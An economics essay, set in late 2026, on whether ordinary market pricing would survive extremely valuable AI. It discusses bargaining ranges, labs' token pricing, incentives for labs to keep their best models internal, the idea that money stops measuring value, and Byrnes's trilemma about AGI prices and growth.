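# Extremely valuable AI and the limits of market pricing

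## How prices form and what it would mean for them to fail

The question in pricing extremely valuable AI is whether an ordinary market, in which sellers set a price and buyers accept or refuse it, would still work for a system whose use is worth enormous sums. Such a system is often called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Another common name is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a looser term for a system that can do roughly the range of intellectual work that people do. Some companies use this term in their contracts. The likely sellers are the labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

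Some people expect prices to fail for extremely valuable AI because labs would refuse to sell it, buyers could not bid what it is worth, or money would stop measuring the gain. Others think this is confused, because nothing is infinitely valuable or because competition will keep AI cheap however valuable it becomes. Much of the dispute depends on a few ideas from introductory economics.

### A sale in numbers

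Suppose a drug company expects a year's use of a lab's best model to add $80 million to its profits. If no other model is on the market and the company has the money or can borrow it, the most it would pay is $80 million. This is its willingness to pay. The lab's willingness to accept is the least it would take for the year's use. If the lab could earn $30 million by running the model on the same computers for its own projects, it won't sell for less than that. The prices from $30 million to $80 million are the bargaining range. Any price inside it leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the price they agree on depends on their patience, skill and alternatives.

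The price depends heavily on each party's outside option, the economists' term for what it gets if the deal fails. The lab's outside option is the $30 million from its own projects. If a rival lab offers a slightly worse model for $25 million, and that model would add $60 million to the drug company's profits, the company's outside option is $35 million. It will then pay the first lab at most $45 million. The bargaining range narrows from $50 million to $15 million, although the first model is as useful as before.

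If the rival cuts its price to $5 million, the company will pay the first lab at most $25 million, and they won't make a deal. The company buys the rival's model, and the lab continues with its own projects. The market has worked properly here, as it often has when a sale doesn't happen.

A person's willingness to pay is limited to what they own or can borrow, while their willingness to accept has no upper limit. A man with $10,000 and no credit can bid only $10,000 for an operation that would save his life, yet he might refuse $10 million to go without it, even though the operation matters equally to him in both cases.

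When thousands of buyers and sellers trade something, its price becomes a price signal, information about scarcity and demand that people use to decide what to make, buy and invest in. Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in 1945. When tin becomes more expensive, its users economise, and they don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Similarly, a high price for AI leads chip makers to build more and customers to save the model for jobs that justify the expense. So a price can fail by not existing, but it can also fail less visibly, when people keep paying it but learn nothing useful from it.

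### Water and diamonds

Adam Smith noted in 1776 that hardly anything is more useful than water, yet it costs almost nothing, while diamonds have little practical use and are very expensive. A century later, economists settled on an explanation that distinguishes total value, which is what it is worth to have a good at all, from marginal value, which is what one more unit is worth to someone who already has some.

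A household with no water would give nearly everything it owns for the first ten litres of the day. It would use the next hundred for washing, and later ones for watering the lawn. With a working tap, the household only decides whether to use a little more, and another litre is worth a fraction of a cent to it. Every litre sells at the same rate, so the low value of water for the lawn also sets the price of water for drinking. Diamonds cost more because they are scarce enough that the next one still goes to someone who badly wants it.

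AI could be worth trillions in total and still have a low price per unit, and a low price would not be evidence that it is worth little. Water is cheap despite its great total value because it is plentiful and sellers charge by the litre. The owner of the only well in a desert could instead offer a thirsty traveller all or nothing. The traveller would then weigh the price against the total value of the water, and might pay as much as everything he carries. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI comes down to whether labs will sell a plentiful product by the unit, as a water utility does, or be able to charge for its total value, as the well owner can.

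### How labs sell AI in late 2026

AI labs currently charge for their models by metered use, as water companies charge for water. The unit is the token, a small piece of text; a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Firms that connect their own software to a lab's model, an arrangement called API access, pay one rate for the tokens they send and a higher rate for the tokens the model writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 and $20 from December 1, after a promotion at half those prices.

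Anthropic also gives a sample bill for an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model than Fable. The session takes in 50,000 tokens for 20 cents and writes 15,000 for 30 cents. Running time adds 8 cents, which brings the total to 58 cents whether the code repairs a hobbyist's website or a bank's trading system.

Labs vary their prices among customers to some extent, mostly by how soon they need results. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background work that can wait up to eight hours, and charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service, rising to six times in March 2027. A customer who pays triple to get the same tokens sooner reveals something about their willingness to pay, but little about what the answer is worth.

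Individuals mostly buy subscriptions, which limit how much they can use in a given period. Anthropic sells three paid tiers, Pro, Max and Ultra. Max allows five times as much use per week as Pro, and Ultra allows ten times as much. Free users can't use Fable, Pro users pay extra for it, and Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half their weekly allowance on it. Large organisations sign contracts with the AI companies. OpenAI bills some of them by the token, at rates their contracts can discount, and Anthropic offers annual terms with incentives for customers who commit to a level of spending. All these arrangements charge for use or access rather than for results, as a royalty on a drug that the AI helped to discover would.

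It is unclear how much we can infer from current AI prices. According to Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, cheap consumer subscriptions are among the labs' most heavily subsidised products, with investors covering the difference. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Evans cites widely reported gross margins of 40–50% on running the models, but these exclude the cost of training the next ones, which he puts far above revenue. He places the token price somewhere in the bargaining range between the sellers' marginal cost and the buyers' return, but says nobody knows what either end will be. Computing capacity is short, much more is under construction, and many customers can't yet say what they get for their money.

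### Cheap last year's model, dear this year's

The price of any given level of ability falls very fast, while the newest abilities stay comparatively expensive. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares this to model years in cars. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in late 2021, and three years later a model of the same quality cost $0.06. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how quickly the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks had fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the declines across all the scores measured ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

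Those figures are for a fixed level of ability. Prices fall more slowly within a market tier, where the models keep improving. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

Labs rarely cut the prices of old models. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, at $15 and $75, nearly twice the price of the far more capable Fable 5.2. Old abilities get cheaper because newer, smaller models can do the same work. Haiku 4.5, the cheapest model on Anthropic's previous list, cost $1 and $5, and its successor costs a tenth of that for all but very long prompts. The same update made the top model a fifth cheaper than Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The frontier price does fall, but slowly, so Watkins's claim in August that it "does not fall;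 it resets" now looks slightly too strong. Fable still costs 80 times as much per token as the cheapest Claude.

Lower AI prices haven't led to lower bills, because people find more uses for AI as it gets cheaper. AI agents, which plan, use tools and check their own work, go through many more tokens than a chatbot does. In Watkins's example, if the price of a unit of work drops from a dollar to ten cents but the job goes from needing one unit to fifty, the bill rises from one dollar to five. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after a coding agent spread to 5,000 engineers, at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month.

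### Four things that "pricing breaks down" can mean

None of this amounts to a breakdown. People who predict one may mean any of at least four different failures, and they don't always say which.

In the simplest case, no bid satisfies the seller. The drug company in the earlier example gains $80 million from the model, but if the lab could earn $500 million by using the same computers for its own projects, no price would suit both. Firms often use their own products when that pays better than selling them. Here, though, it means that outsiders can't get the best AI by bidding for it, and there is no public price to show what it is worth.

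A buyer may also be unable to raise as much money as the model is worth to it. Suppose the model is worth $80 billion to the drug company, which can raise only $5 billion. It bids $5 billion, and so does a second company that can raise the same amount but would gain only $6 billion. The bids then reflect how much money each company can raise and give very little indication of which would make better use of the model. Borrowing against the future gain would help if lenders believed the gain would come.

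A buyer and seller may also have ample money and want to trade, but have no idea whether the model will produce nothing or a drug worth billions. Any fixed price is then a gamble that one of them may badly regret. Businesses face milder versions of this uncertainty with oil leases and film rights.

The strangest possibility is that money no longer buys what the parties want. If AI did nearly all work and ordinary goods were almost free, the lab's owners might still care about political influence, safety, or a say in how others use the technology, and perhaps none of these would be for sale. The drug company could then offer ten times as much and the owners would have no particular reason to accept. Prices might persist, but they would be a poor guide to what people cared about.

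Infinite value matters less to these pricing problems than the rhetoric suggests. A lab that turns down $80 million because it can make $500 million is comparing two finite sums. Buyers with too little money and gains that nobody can know also cause problems at finite values. Only the extreme claims need infinity: that the lab would refuse every possible sum, or that no amount of money could replace what the AI provides. Even a lab that refused every sum might not value its model infinitely, since it could simply have run out of things that more money would get it. A proof that nothing is infinitely valuable would therefore rule out only the extreme claims.

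There are four main views about these possibilities, and a person can consistently hold more than one. The first is that the best AI is worth more to its maker than any customer could pay, so labs will keep it for themselves. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI would change the economy so much that money would stop measuring value. Sceptics of both views reply that nothing is infinitely valuable, and that people put finite prices on even the most serious things whenever they make trade-offs. Others think AI's value will hardly affect its price, because competition from rival labs and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, will keep the price close to the cost of supplying it.

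## The view that the best AI is worth more kept than sold

A lab with a strong enough model might gain more by using it than by selling it, whatever customers offer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They think labs have strong incentives to use their most capable systems this way, because automating scarce expertise, including in AI research, gives a company a very valuable advantage. The lab can also get more from the model than a customer could, because its staff can run versions without the refusals and filters that outsiders get, connect them to the company's code and let them launch training runs.

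The case for keeping the model is that some uses lose value when shared, customers can turn into competitors, and serving customers takes up computers that the lab could use for research. None of these reasons requires the model to be infinitely valuable.

### A trading gap worth $1 million

Abramovitch (2026), in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, expects labs to start making money by running businesses on models they don't sell. His main example comes from his former work as a quantitative trader. Suppose bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and $100 million a year is traded across that gap. Someone who notices this can earn $1 million a year by buying on the cheap exchange and selling on the expensive one. If they tell a second firm, the two compete for the same trades, and Abramovitch guesses that the gap narrows to about 0.5%. That leaves $500,000 a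 year, or $250,000 for each firm if they split it equally, which is an assumption added here. The secret is then worth $250,000 a year to the buyer, but sharing it costs the seller $750,000 a year, so no price would benefit both.

The same test applies to any sale of this kind. Let K be what the owner earns by keeping the secret, S what the owner still earns after sharing it, and G what the buyer gains. The owner wants at least K − S and the buyer will pay at most G, so a sale is possible only if G ≥ K − S, or S + G ≥ K. Together they must earn at least as much as the owner earned alone, but here they earn half as much.

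Selling to more buyers increases the owner's loss. Abramovitch's rule is that the total value of a trading edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. With ten firms, the gap would yield $100,000 a year in total, or $10,000 each. An owner who sold the secret to the nine others could collect at most $90,000 a year from them and would lose $990,000 a year in trading profit. Much of the lost profit goes to other bitcoin traders, who get better prices and whom the owner has no way to charge.

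This is an argument against sharing the secret, but not necessarily against selling it. The owner could sell it to a single firm and stop trading on it. If that firm had lower costs and could earn $1.2 million from the gap, any price between $1 million and $1.2 million would work. A lab could likewise give one trading company exclusive use of a model in some market, and Abramovitch mentions partnerships as an alternative to the lab's own trading firm. So the example gives a lab a reason not to sell the same model to every hedge fund, but it doesn't show that the lab has to do the trading itself.

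Trading also isn't big enough to replace selling AI. Abramovitch thinks a lab could set up a trading firm within a year and make $1 billion or more from it after expenses, but he estimates the whole industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. Funding rounds valued OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) calculated that the two would need combined revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion a year within ten years to justify those valuations, depending on the discount rate and profit margin. The entire trading industry's net revenue is 27% of the lower figure.

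A reader of Abramovitch's essay asked why shopping centre owners rent units to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch replied that there are gains to specialisation. Landlords are good at building and can charge high rents on a good site, while plenty of people can make coffee, and the margins are mostly low. He claims only that some businesses could be so profitable that a lab would want to keep the best model for itself.

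Most uses of AI seem closer to the coffee shop. Two drug companies working on different diseases hardly affect each other's profits, and an AI lab that wanted to replace them would have to run clinical trials and get drugs approved. Firms that own the laboratories, factories or distribution networks may also end up with much of the gain. Peterson describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments and the biotech company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The project cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%, and Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. A much more capable AI could do more of what Ginkgo does, so specialisation is a weaker reason to sell in the long run, but laboratories and regulatory approval would still take time.

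### Customers who become competitors

A lab also has to consider what its customers will do with the model. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then buy access to GPT-8 and use it to train GPT-9. The follower would take the lead after spending far less on research, because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8.

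The trading test applies here too. Two labs with equally good models will usually undercut each other and together earn less than one would alone, so the follower can't afford to compensate the leader for giving up its lead. Labs' refusal to sell to some buyers is therefore unsurprising. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in 2025 that it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The State of AI.

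Rival labs can learn from a model that someone else has bought, so refusing to sell to them doesn't solve the problem. They can use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one. OpenAI has accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of doing this. A former Anthropic researcher thinks it is basically impossible to prevent distillation completely, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Will Anthropic and OpenAI stop selling businesses their most advanced AI?* (Long, 2026). If so, even selling to a drug company carries some risk that a rival will distill the model.

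But no single customer has to cover that risk. Suppose that selling the model would let rivals catch up and cost the lab $10 billion. A drug company that offers $80 million can't make up for that loss, but 125 such customers can, because the lab suffers the loss only once, however many customers it has. The lab should compare the loss with everything it would earn from selling, which could be very large for a general-purpose model.

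A lab can also sell the model while restricting the uses that help rivals most. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to develop competing models with Claude. In June 2026 Anthropic also made Fable 5 less effective at frontier model development without telling the affected users, though it dropped the secrecy after protests, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If that estimate is roughly right, a lab can block the most dangerous use and still keep nearly all its sales. But the limits wouldn't stop rivals from distilling the model's other answers.

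Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a similar choice. A developer sells its model to a company that builds an application on it, knowing that a competitor will arrive in the next period. The developer sets a fee and decides how much technical information to publish. Publishing more makes its model easier to adapt but also helps the competitor's model. The application company gains experience with the first model, which gives it a reason to stay. When that experience matters little, the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee before the competitor arrives. When it matters more, the developer publishes less to keep the customer from switching, and when it matters a lot, the developer cuts the fee and publishes somewhat more again.

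The developer sells in all these cases. Merging with the application company raises their joint profit when experience with the model matters enough, but can lower it otherwise, because the merged firm gives up the chance to use a competitor's model that is cheaper to adapt. However, the customer in this analysis never trains a rival AI, so we can't conclude much about Whitfill's case from the results.

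Customers also worry about competition. In July 2026 Semafor reported that companies feared lab engineers sent to help them would learn how their businesses work, and that the labs would then compete with them. A company that believes this will pay less for the model, which narrows the bargaining range even if the lab is keen to sell.

### Computers the lab could use itself

Labs have a limited number of computers, and those serving customers aren't running the lab's experiments. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) guessed that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in AI researchers' salaries. If so, a customer would have to pay more than ten times the cost of the computing for the sale to be worth more to the lab than its own research.

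That ratio can't hold for every computer, though. A lab will presumably run its most promising experiments first, so each additional experiment is worth less. At some point another hour of computing is worth more to a customer than to the lab, and the lab should sell it. Refusing every offer would make sense only if the lab had so much good research to do that even its least useful experiment was worth more than the best bid.

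Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doesn't expect labs to stop selling their AI. In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pressed him on why a lab that believed in fast progress wouldn't put more of its computing into research. Amodei answered that a lab with no revenue couldn't raise money or buy more computing for the next year. A lab that did no training would fall behind and lose its customers, so he expects every company to divide its computing between training models and serving customers.

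He illustrated this with made-up numbers. A lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half for training and half for customers, who pay it $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Raising the training share to 70% would give it 1.4 times as much computing for training, but he thinks the model would be only slightly better, because progress depends on the logarithm of the computing used. If revenue fell in proportion to the computing left for customers, the lab would take in $90 billion and lose $10 billion. The slightly better model would have to be worth $60 billion a year to make up for the lost revenue.

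I think there are two gaps in this reply.

A lab needs income, but it doesn't have to sell access to get it. Profits from Abramovitch's trading firm would also pay for computers, and a lab inside a large technology company can draw on the parent's other profits. The returns to research might also diminish more slowly once AI does most of the work.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, worries that as AI speeds up AI research, the leading lab will lose more and gain less by releasing its best model. Building safeguards and user interfaces, dealing with lawyers and training the model for office work would slow its research. The lab would also expect to earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a bit more of its current AI. This forecast is based on incentives and depends on investors being willing to wait.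 Abramovitch doubts they will wait long, because he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly one more round of funding before they must turn a profit.

### How the size of the lead matters

In July 2026 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* that withholding the best model may be most profitable when a lab is only slightly ahead. If one or two labs have a long lead, he thinks they should sell their models at a high markup. If several labs are almost tied, competition pushes down the price of models, and the labs should sell products built on them. A lab with a narrow lead, which is how he saw OpenAI and Anthropic, is heading toward competing on products anyway, so it may do best to keep its newest model and use it to build software that competitors can't build with older models.

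This makes sense if the lab can't charge much for its model but can charge a lot for the software. But a narrow lead doesn't last, so the lab would have to build its products and win customers before rivals caught up, and even open-weight models are only months behind. Kantrowitz grants that the move would probably demolish the labs' API revenue as they prepare to go public, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just disavowed it. Long adds that Anthropic would risk a large antitrust investigation if it used its position in the API market to hold back competitors.

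Kantrowitz and Patel disagree about whether a lab that is far ahead would sell its best model. Kantrowitz expects it to sell because it can charge so much, while Patel expects it to keep the model because using it for research is worth even more. Patel's case is stronger if AI can rapidly improve itself, and Kantrowitz's if progress stays gradual.

When labs have similarly capable models, each has a reason to sell before the others do. Suppose five labs have equally good models and none is selling. The first to start would have every customer to itself, so an unspoken agreement to hold back would be hard to maintain. Refusing a customer also does little to protect a lab if a rival will serve that customer. For instance, The State of AI reported that in August 2026 Anthropic offered more computing for Claude in the coding tool Cursor within hours of OpenAI cutting Cursor off.

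### What AI researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers about these choices in August and September 2025. They had invited 182. They found seven of the 25 by searching the literature on AI that improves itself, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four others had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

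The interviewers asked whether organisations would release AI that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep it internal. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, ten expected labs to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six gave more complicated answers. The authors also report that 17 of the 25 interviewees thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, which is a looser claim.

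The most common reason for expecting labs to keep their models was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Limited computing power came up in ten, and security or the risk of others copying the model's abilities in six. Among the reasons for expecting labs to sell, financial pressure came up in ten interviews. A startup founder pointed out that labs have to raise another $20 billion or so every year and need growing revenue to show investors. Other reasons were government intervention (seven interviews), the companies' business models and cultures (six), and the difficulty of keeping an advance secret (three). In four interviews, researchers made a version of the shopping-centre point, that labs gain by selling to customers in other industries because those customers know their industries much better than the labs do.

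These numbers show which arguments researchers find natural, but they are weak evidence about what labs will do. The sample was small and not random, and people who study self-improving AI may take the idea more seriously than their colleagues. Field alone devised the categories of reasons, and the team used Claude to classify people's overall positions. And the question was about AI that speeds up AI research, where the case for keeping a model is probably strongest.

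### Selling a weaker model

Several people in this debate expect labs to keep their best models and sell weaker ones. In the interviews, one researcher thought a lab would train a large model, keep it private and distil it into cheaper models for customers. Abramovitch also expects the public to get second-best models, and some people replying to Whitfill suggest selling narrow models or finished products.

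A lab could profit by keeping its best model and selling a weaker one. Suppose the best model would add $80 million to a drug company's profits, but selling it would cost the lab $100 million by helping its rivals. No price would benefit both. If a weaker model would add $60 million and selling it would cost the lab only $10 million, any price between $10 million and $60 million leaves both better off. The lab can also sell a model's results without selling access to the model. According to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), Anthropic did this in August 2026 with a code-scanning service that runs on Mythos 5, a model it hadn't released for general use.

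A lab could therefore have millions of customers and still refuse every offer for its best model. Patel wants to limit the gap between the models labs use and the ones they sell. He would forbid labs to use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. This rule would remove much of the research advantage of keeping a model private, but a lab could still use an unreleased model to trade.

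## The view that money stops measuring value

Until 2025, OpenAI advised investors in OpenAI Global, LLC to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to say "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". This advice appeared in the company's operating agreement, which also said that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.

The warning may go back to 2019. In March of that year, OpenAI (2019) announced its first for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns. The announcement mentioned that the paperwork for investors and employees began with "big purple boxes" on the priority of OpenAI's mission. A draft of the announcement, cited by the judge in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said investors were clear that they "should never expect a profit". The wording about money quoted above is probably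 later, because it names OpenAI Global, LLC, which had replaced OpenAI LP as the investment vehicle by January 2023. The warning also appeared on a web page about OpenAI's structure. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer group that wanted California to investigate OpenAI, dated the page June 28, 2023. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its *Our structure* now describes ordinary shares and contains no warning.

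The sentence expresses only uncertainty, but journalists have read more into it. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* took it to mean that money may become obsolete, and heise online's *Investments are donations* took it to be the reason investors might not get their money back. The agreement gave a more ordinary reason for not expecting a profit: the company put its mission first. A risk warning also protects the company that writes it, so the sentence is weak evidence of what OpenAI expected.

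Money could stop measuring value after AGI in at least three ways. People might run out of things to want. Courts and governments might stop enforcing ownership, so that a share or a bank balance would no longer entitle its holder to anything. Or supply and demand might change so fast that no price lasts long enough to be informative. The arguments for these three possibilities are quite different, and two of them conflict.

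### Running out of things to want

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine described the first possibility in a 2023 hypothetical in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence and pays its investors their capped return. The superintelligence then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody lacks anything, and capitalism ends. The investors still have their money, but they no longer need to buy anything with it.

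Economists often describe the declining value of money with logarithmic utility, u(W) = ln W, where W is a person's wealth and u measures how well off they are. An extra dollar adds about 1/W to utility, so it is worth a thousandth as much to someone with $100 million as to someone with $100,000. But utility never stops rising with wealth, because each doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69, whether it takes a person from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 billion to $200 billion.

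With this function, people keep trading as they get richer, but at higher prices. Suppose a medical treatment is worth 0.69 to someone, as much as doubling their wealth. They would pay up to half their wealth for it, which is $50,000 if they have $100,000 and $50 million if they have $100 million. Richer sellers also ask for more. A lab owner with $10 billion would want at least another $10 billion to sell something worth 0.69 to her.

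Money stops measuring value only if the utility of wealth has a ceiling. One example is u(W) = −1/W, with wealth in millions of dollars, which rises towards zero but never reaches it. An owner with $10 million has a utility from wealth of −0.1. If control over how others use her model adds 0.02 to her utility, she will give it up for $2.5 million, which raises her utility from wealth to −0.08 and exactly offsets the loss. With $100 million, her utility from wealth is −0.01, so any further amount of money would add less than 0.01. She would refuse every offer, even though control still adds only 0.02 to her utility.

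The satiation argument depends on some people, though not necessarily everyone, being close to the point where more money has no value to them. It isn't enough that a dollar matters less to the rich. If the lab's owners reach that point, their customers can want the model as much as ever and still have nothing to offer that the owners value.

Probably few people have such a ceiling, because people want things that AI can't make plentiful, such as a particular house by the sea or a higher status than their neighbours. Rich people would presumably bid against each other for these. People also value some things because a human does them. Chess tournaments still feature human players, although no human can beat the best computers.

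General material comfort is also a long way off, even if the rich are willing to help. The essayist L Rudolf L calculated what would happen if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, to roughly 70,000 times its present level, before that 1% could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This wouldn't take long if the economy doubled every few months, but otherwise it would take generations.

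### When nobody enforces ownership

A share in a company is only worth something if somebody makes the company honour it. In the argument about prices below, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, though he finds these assumptions highly dubious. He mainly expects AI to take over, which he thinks would make the whole discussion of prices rather moot.

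Ownership could also fail while humans remain in charge. L Rudolf L points out that governments today depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can strike or refuse orders. If AI does all the work and most of the fighting, a government no longer needs their cooperation. He argues from this that ordinary people will lose influence while the owners of capital keep theirs. But the argument seems to apply to many owners too, because someone who owns a data centre and has no army depends, like a worker, on the goodwill of whoever controls the AI soldiers.

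Expropriation doesn't necessarily eliminate prices. If a government seized every data centre and then traded computing with other governments, the computing would still have a price, but the former owners would have nothing to sell. For an OpenAI investor, this is as bad as money becoming worthless, but it is a different event. Prices would disappear entirely only if trade stopped, for instance because a single AI system planned the whole economy. L Rudolf L makes an exception for that case, but otherwise expects many parties to keep trading at prices that humans may never see.

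### Byrnes's trilemma

In January 2025 Byrnes set out a conflict among three principles of traditional economics. The first is that labour keeps its value as its supply grows, because the world has added billions of workers without running out of useful things for them to do. The second is that manufactured goods don't stay expensive when demand for them grows, because firms build more factories and get better at running them. The third is that economies don't sustain growth of more than 100% a year.

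AGI is like both labour and a manufactured good. Byrnes means a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can found companies, do research and learn new skills. The labour principle implies that this package will stay expensive, because there will always be additional valuable work for it to do, while the manufacturing principle implies that it will become cheap, because factories will make more and more of it. Byrnes guesses that the computing for a superhuman AGI would cost well under 10 cents an hour.

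Suppose an hour of AGI costs 10 cents to supply and does work worth $50, a figure made up for this example. If the price is close to $50, the suppliers make a profit of almost $49.90 an hour and build as many chips and robots as they can. If it is close to 10 cents, that profit goes to the users, who start every business they can think of. At any price in between, both groups expand. The profit disappears only when the useful work runs out or nobody can build more chips and robots, and Byrnes doesn't expect either to happen until solar cells and factories cover the Earth. Meanwhile, the economy grows by far more than 100% a year.

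The three principles form a trilemma because the labour and manufacturing principles, applied to AGI, together imply explosive growth. Anyone who rejects explosive growth has to say which of those two principles fails. Byrnes instead gives up the limit on growth. He also thinks that AI will end up cheap, but he wants people to argue for this instead of assuming it.

One reader objected that this was ordinary supply and demand. When supply of and demand for AI labour both increase, people use more of it, and the price depends on which increase is larger. Byrnes replied that if demand for socks quadrupled overnight, they would cost more for some weeks or months, until new factories opened and the price returned to about where it was. With AGI, he said, the price has no such level to return to, because each increase in supply makes new uses worthwhile, and these justify still more supply. The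 price at any moment therefore depends on whether supply or demand can expand faster.

The reader accepted this, but added that the race could go differently in different markets, so the price of AI labour in one may be a poor guide to its price in others. Another reader thought that distinguishing old models from new ones resolved the conflict, since last year's AI gets cheap while the latest stays expensive. That matches current token prices, but it leaves open what the latest AI will cost once it can do everything people do.

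Byrnes and the first reader seem to mean different things by equilibrium. Byrnes means a price at which nobody has a reason to expand further, and he is probably right that AGI wouldn't have one for a long time. But a market doesn't need such a price to work. Suppliers could auction the available computing every morning, and each day's price would match buyers to that day's supply. Byrnes discusses what the price will be at a given time, so he isn't claiming there won't be one.

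Fast change makes prices less useful for planning. Suppose the price of an hour of AGI halves every three months and a chip factory takes two years to build. By the time the factory opens, the price will have halved eight times, to 1/256 of what it was when the owners decided to build. The price at the time of that decision is almost useless to them, so they have to rely on forecasts. The trilemma therefore supports the milder kind of failure, in which people keep paying prices but learn little from them.

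It also conflicts with the satiation argument. Byrnes compares AGI with hammers. A town that suddenly had a trillion hammers would have to throw most of them away, but he expects that AGI will always find something else worth doing, in space if necessary. If people had run out of things to want, AGI would be like the hammers. Demand for it would not keep up with supply, and its price would fall to almost nothing.

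### Why capital might matter more

L Rudolf L thinks money will be more powerful after AGI because it will buy talent, which is now the hardest thing for it to buy. For example, Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history and employs almost as many people, but SpaceX is far ahead. Talent is scarce, rich people struggle to recognise it in fields they don't know, and the most talented people often care about something other than pay. AI would remove most of these obstacles. Once an AI is known to be an outstanding researcher, anyone who can afford the computers can run a copy, and the copy won't refuse dull work.

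He concludes that people who own a lot when AI replaces labour will have a permanent advantage. Today someone with no money can become rich or powerful through unusual ability, but that would no longer be possible once ability is for sale. This assumes that the best AI is for sale. If labs keep their best models for themselves, money buys only the second-best researcher, and the advantage goes to people who own shares in the labs.

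Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless governments or disasters prevent it. They think this was mostly wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. As owners accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to them, so wages rose and the return on another machine fell. If machines can do the workers' jobs, the return no longer falls in this way, and those who own and save the most hold a growing share of wealth. Trammell and Patel therefore favour a progressive tax on capital that countries would levy together, which would make little sense if money were about to stop measuring value.

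### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what wages and prices would be in such an economy. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an Anthropic advisory council. In his model, output comes from many kinds of work, and a person can do one unit of any work they have the skill for. A computer can do the same unit with α units of computing, where α varies by kind of work. AGI means that α is finite for every kind, so computers can do all of the work, though some of it may be too expensive to be worthwhile. The total amount of computing grows without limit.

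He divides work into supplementary and bottleneck work. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which he suggests may include crafts, hospitality and customer support. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand along with the economy, or it becomes "infinitely valuable".

The view that money stops measuring value is about values that can grow without limit, which is different from the claim that some things are beyond price. Suppose 100 people do all the repairs in an economy and computers do everything else. For simplicity, let output be the square root of the product of the number of repairers and the units of computing. With 100 units of computing, output is 100, and another repairer would add about 0.5. With 10,000 units, another repairer would add about 5, and with a million units, about 50. If computing keeps growing without limit and the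 number of repairers doesn't grow, the value of another repairer will eventually exceed any given number, though it will always be finite.

AGI limits how high the repairers' wage can rise. Suppose a computer can replace one repairer with 20 units of computing. While there are fewer than 2,000 units in total, computing is more useful elsewhere. Beyond that point some computing goes into repairs, and nobody will pay a repairer more than 20 units of computing are worth, so the wage, which starts at 0.5, stops rising at about 2.24. With a million units of computing, output is about 112,000, compared with 10,000 if only people could do repairs. The repairers' share of income falls from a half to 0.2%.

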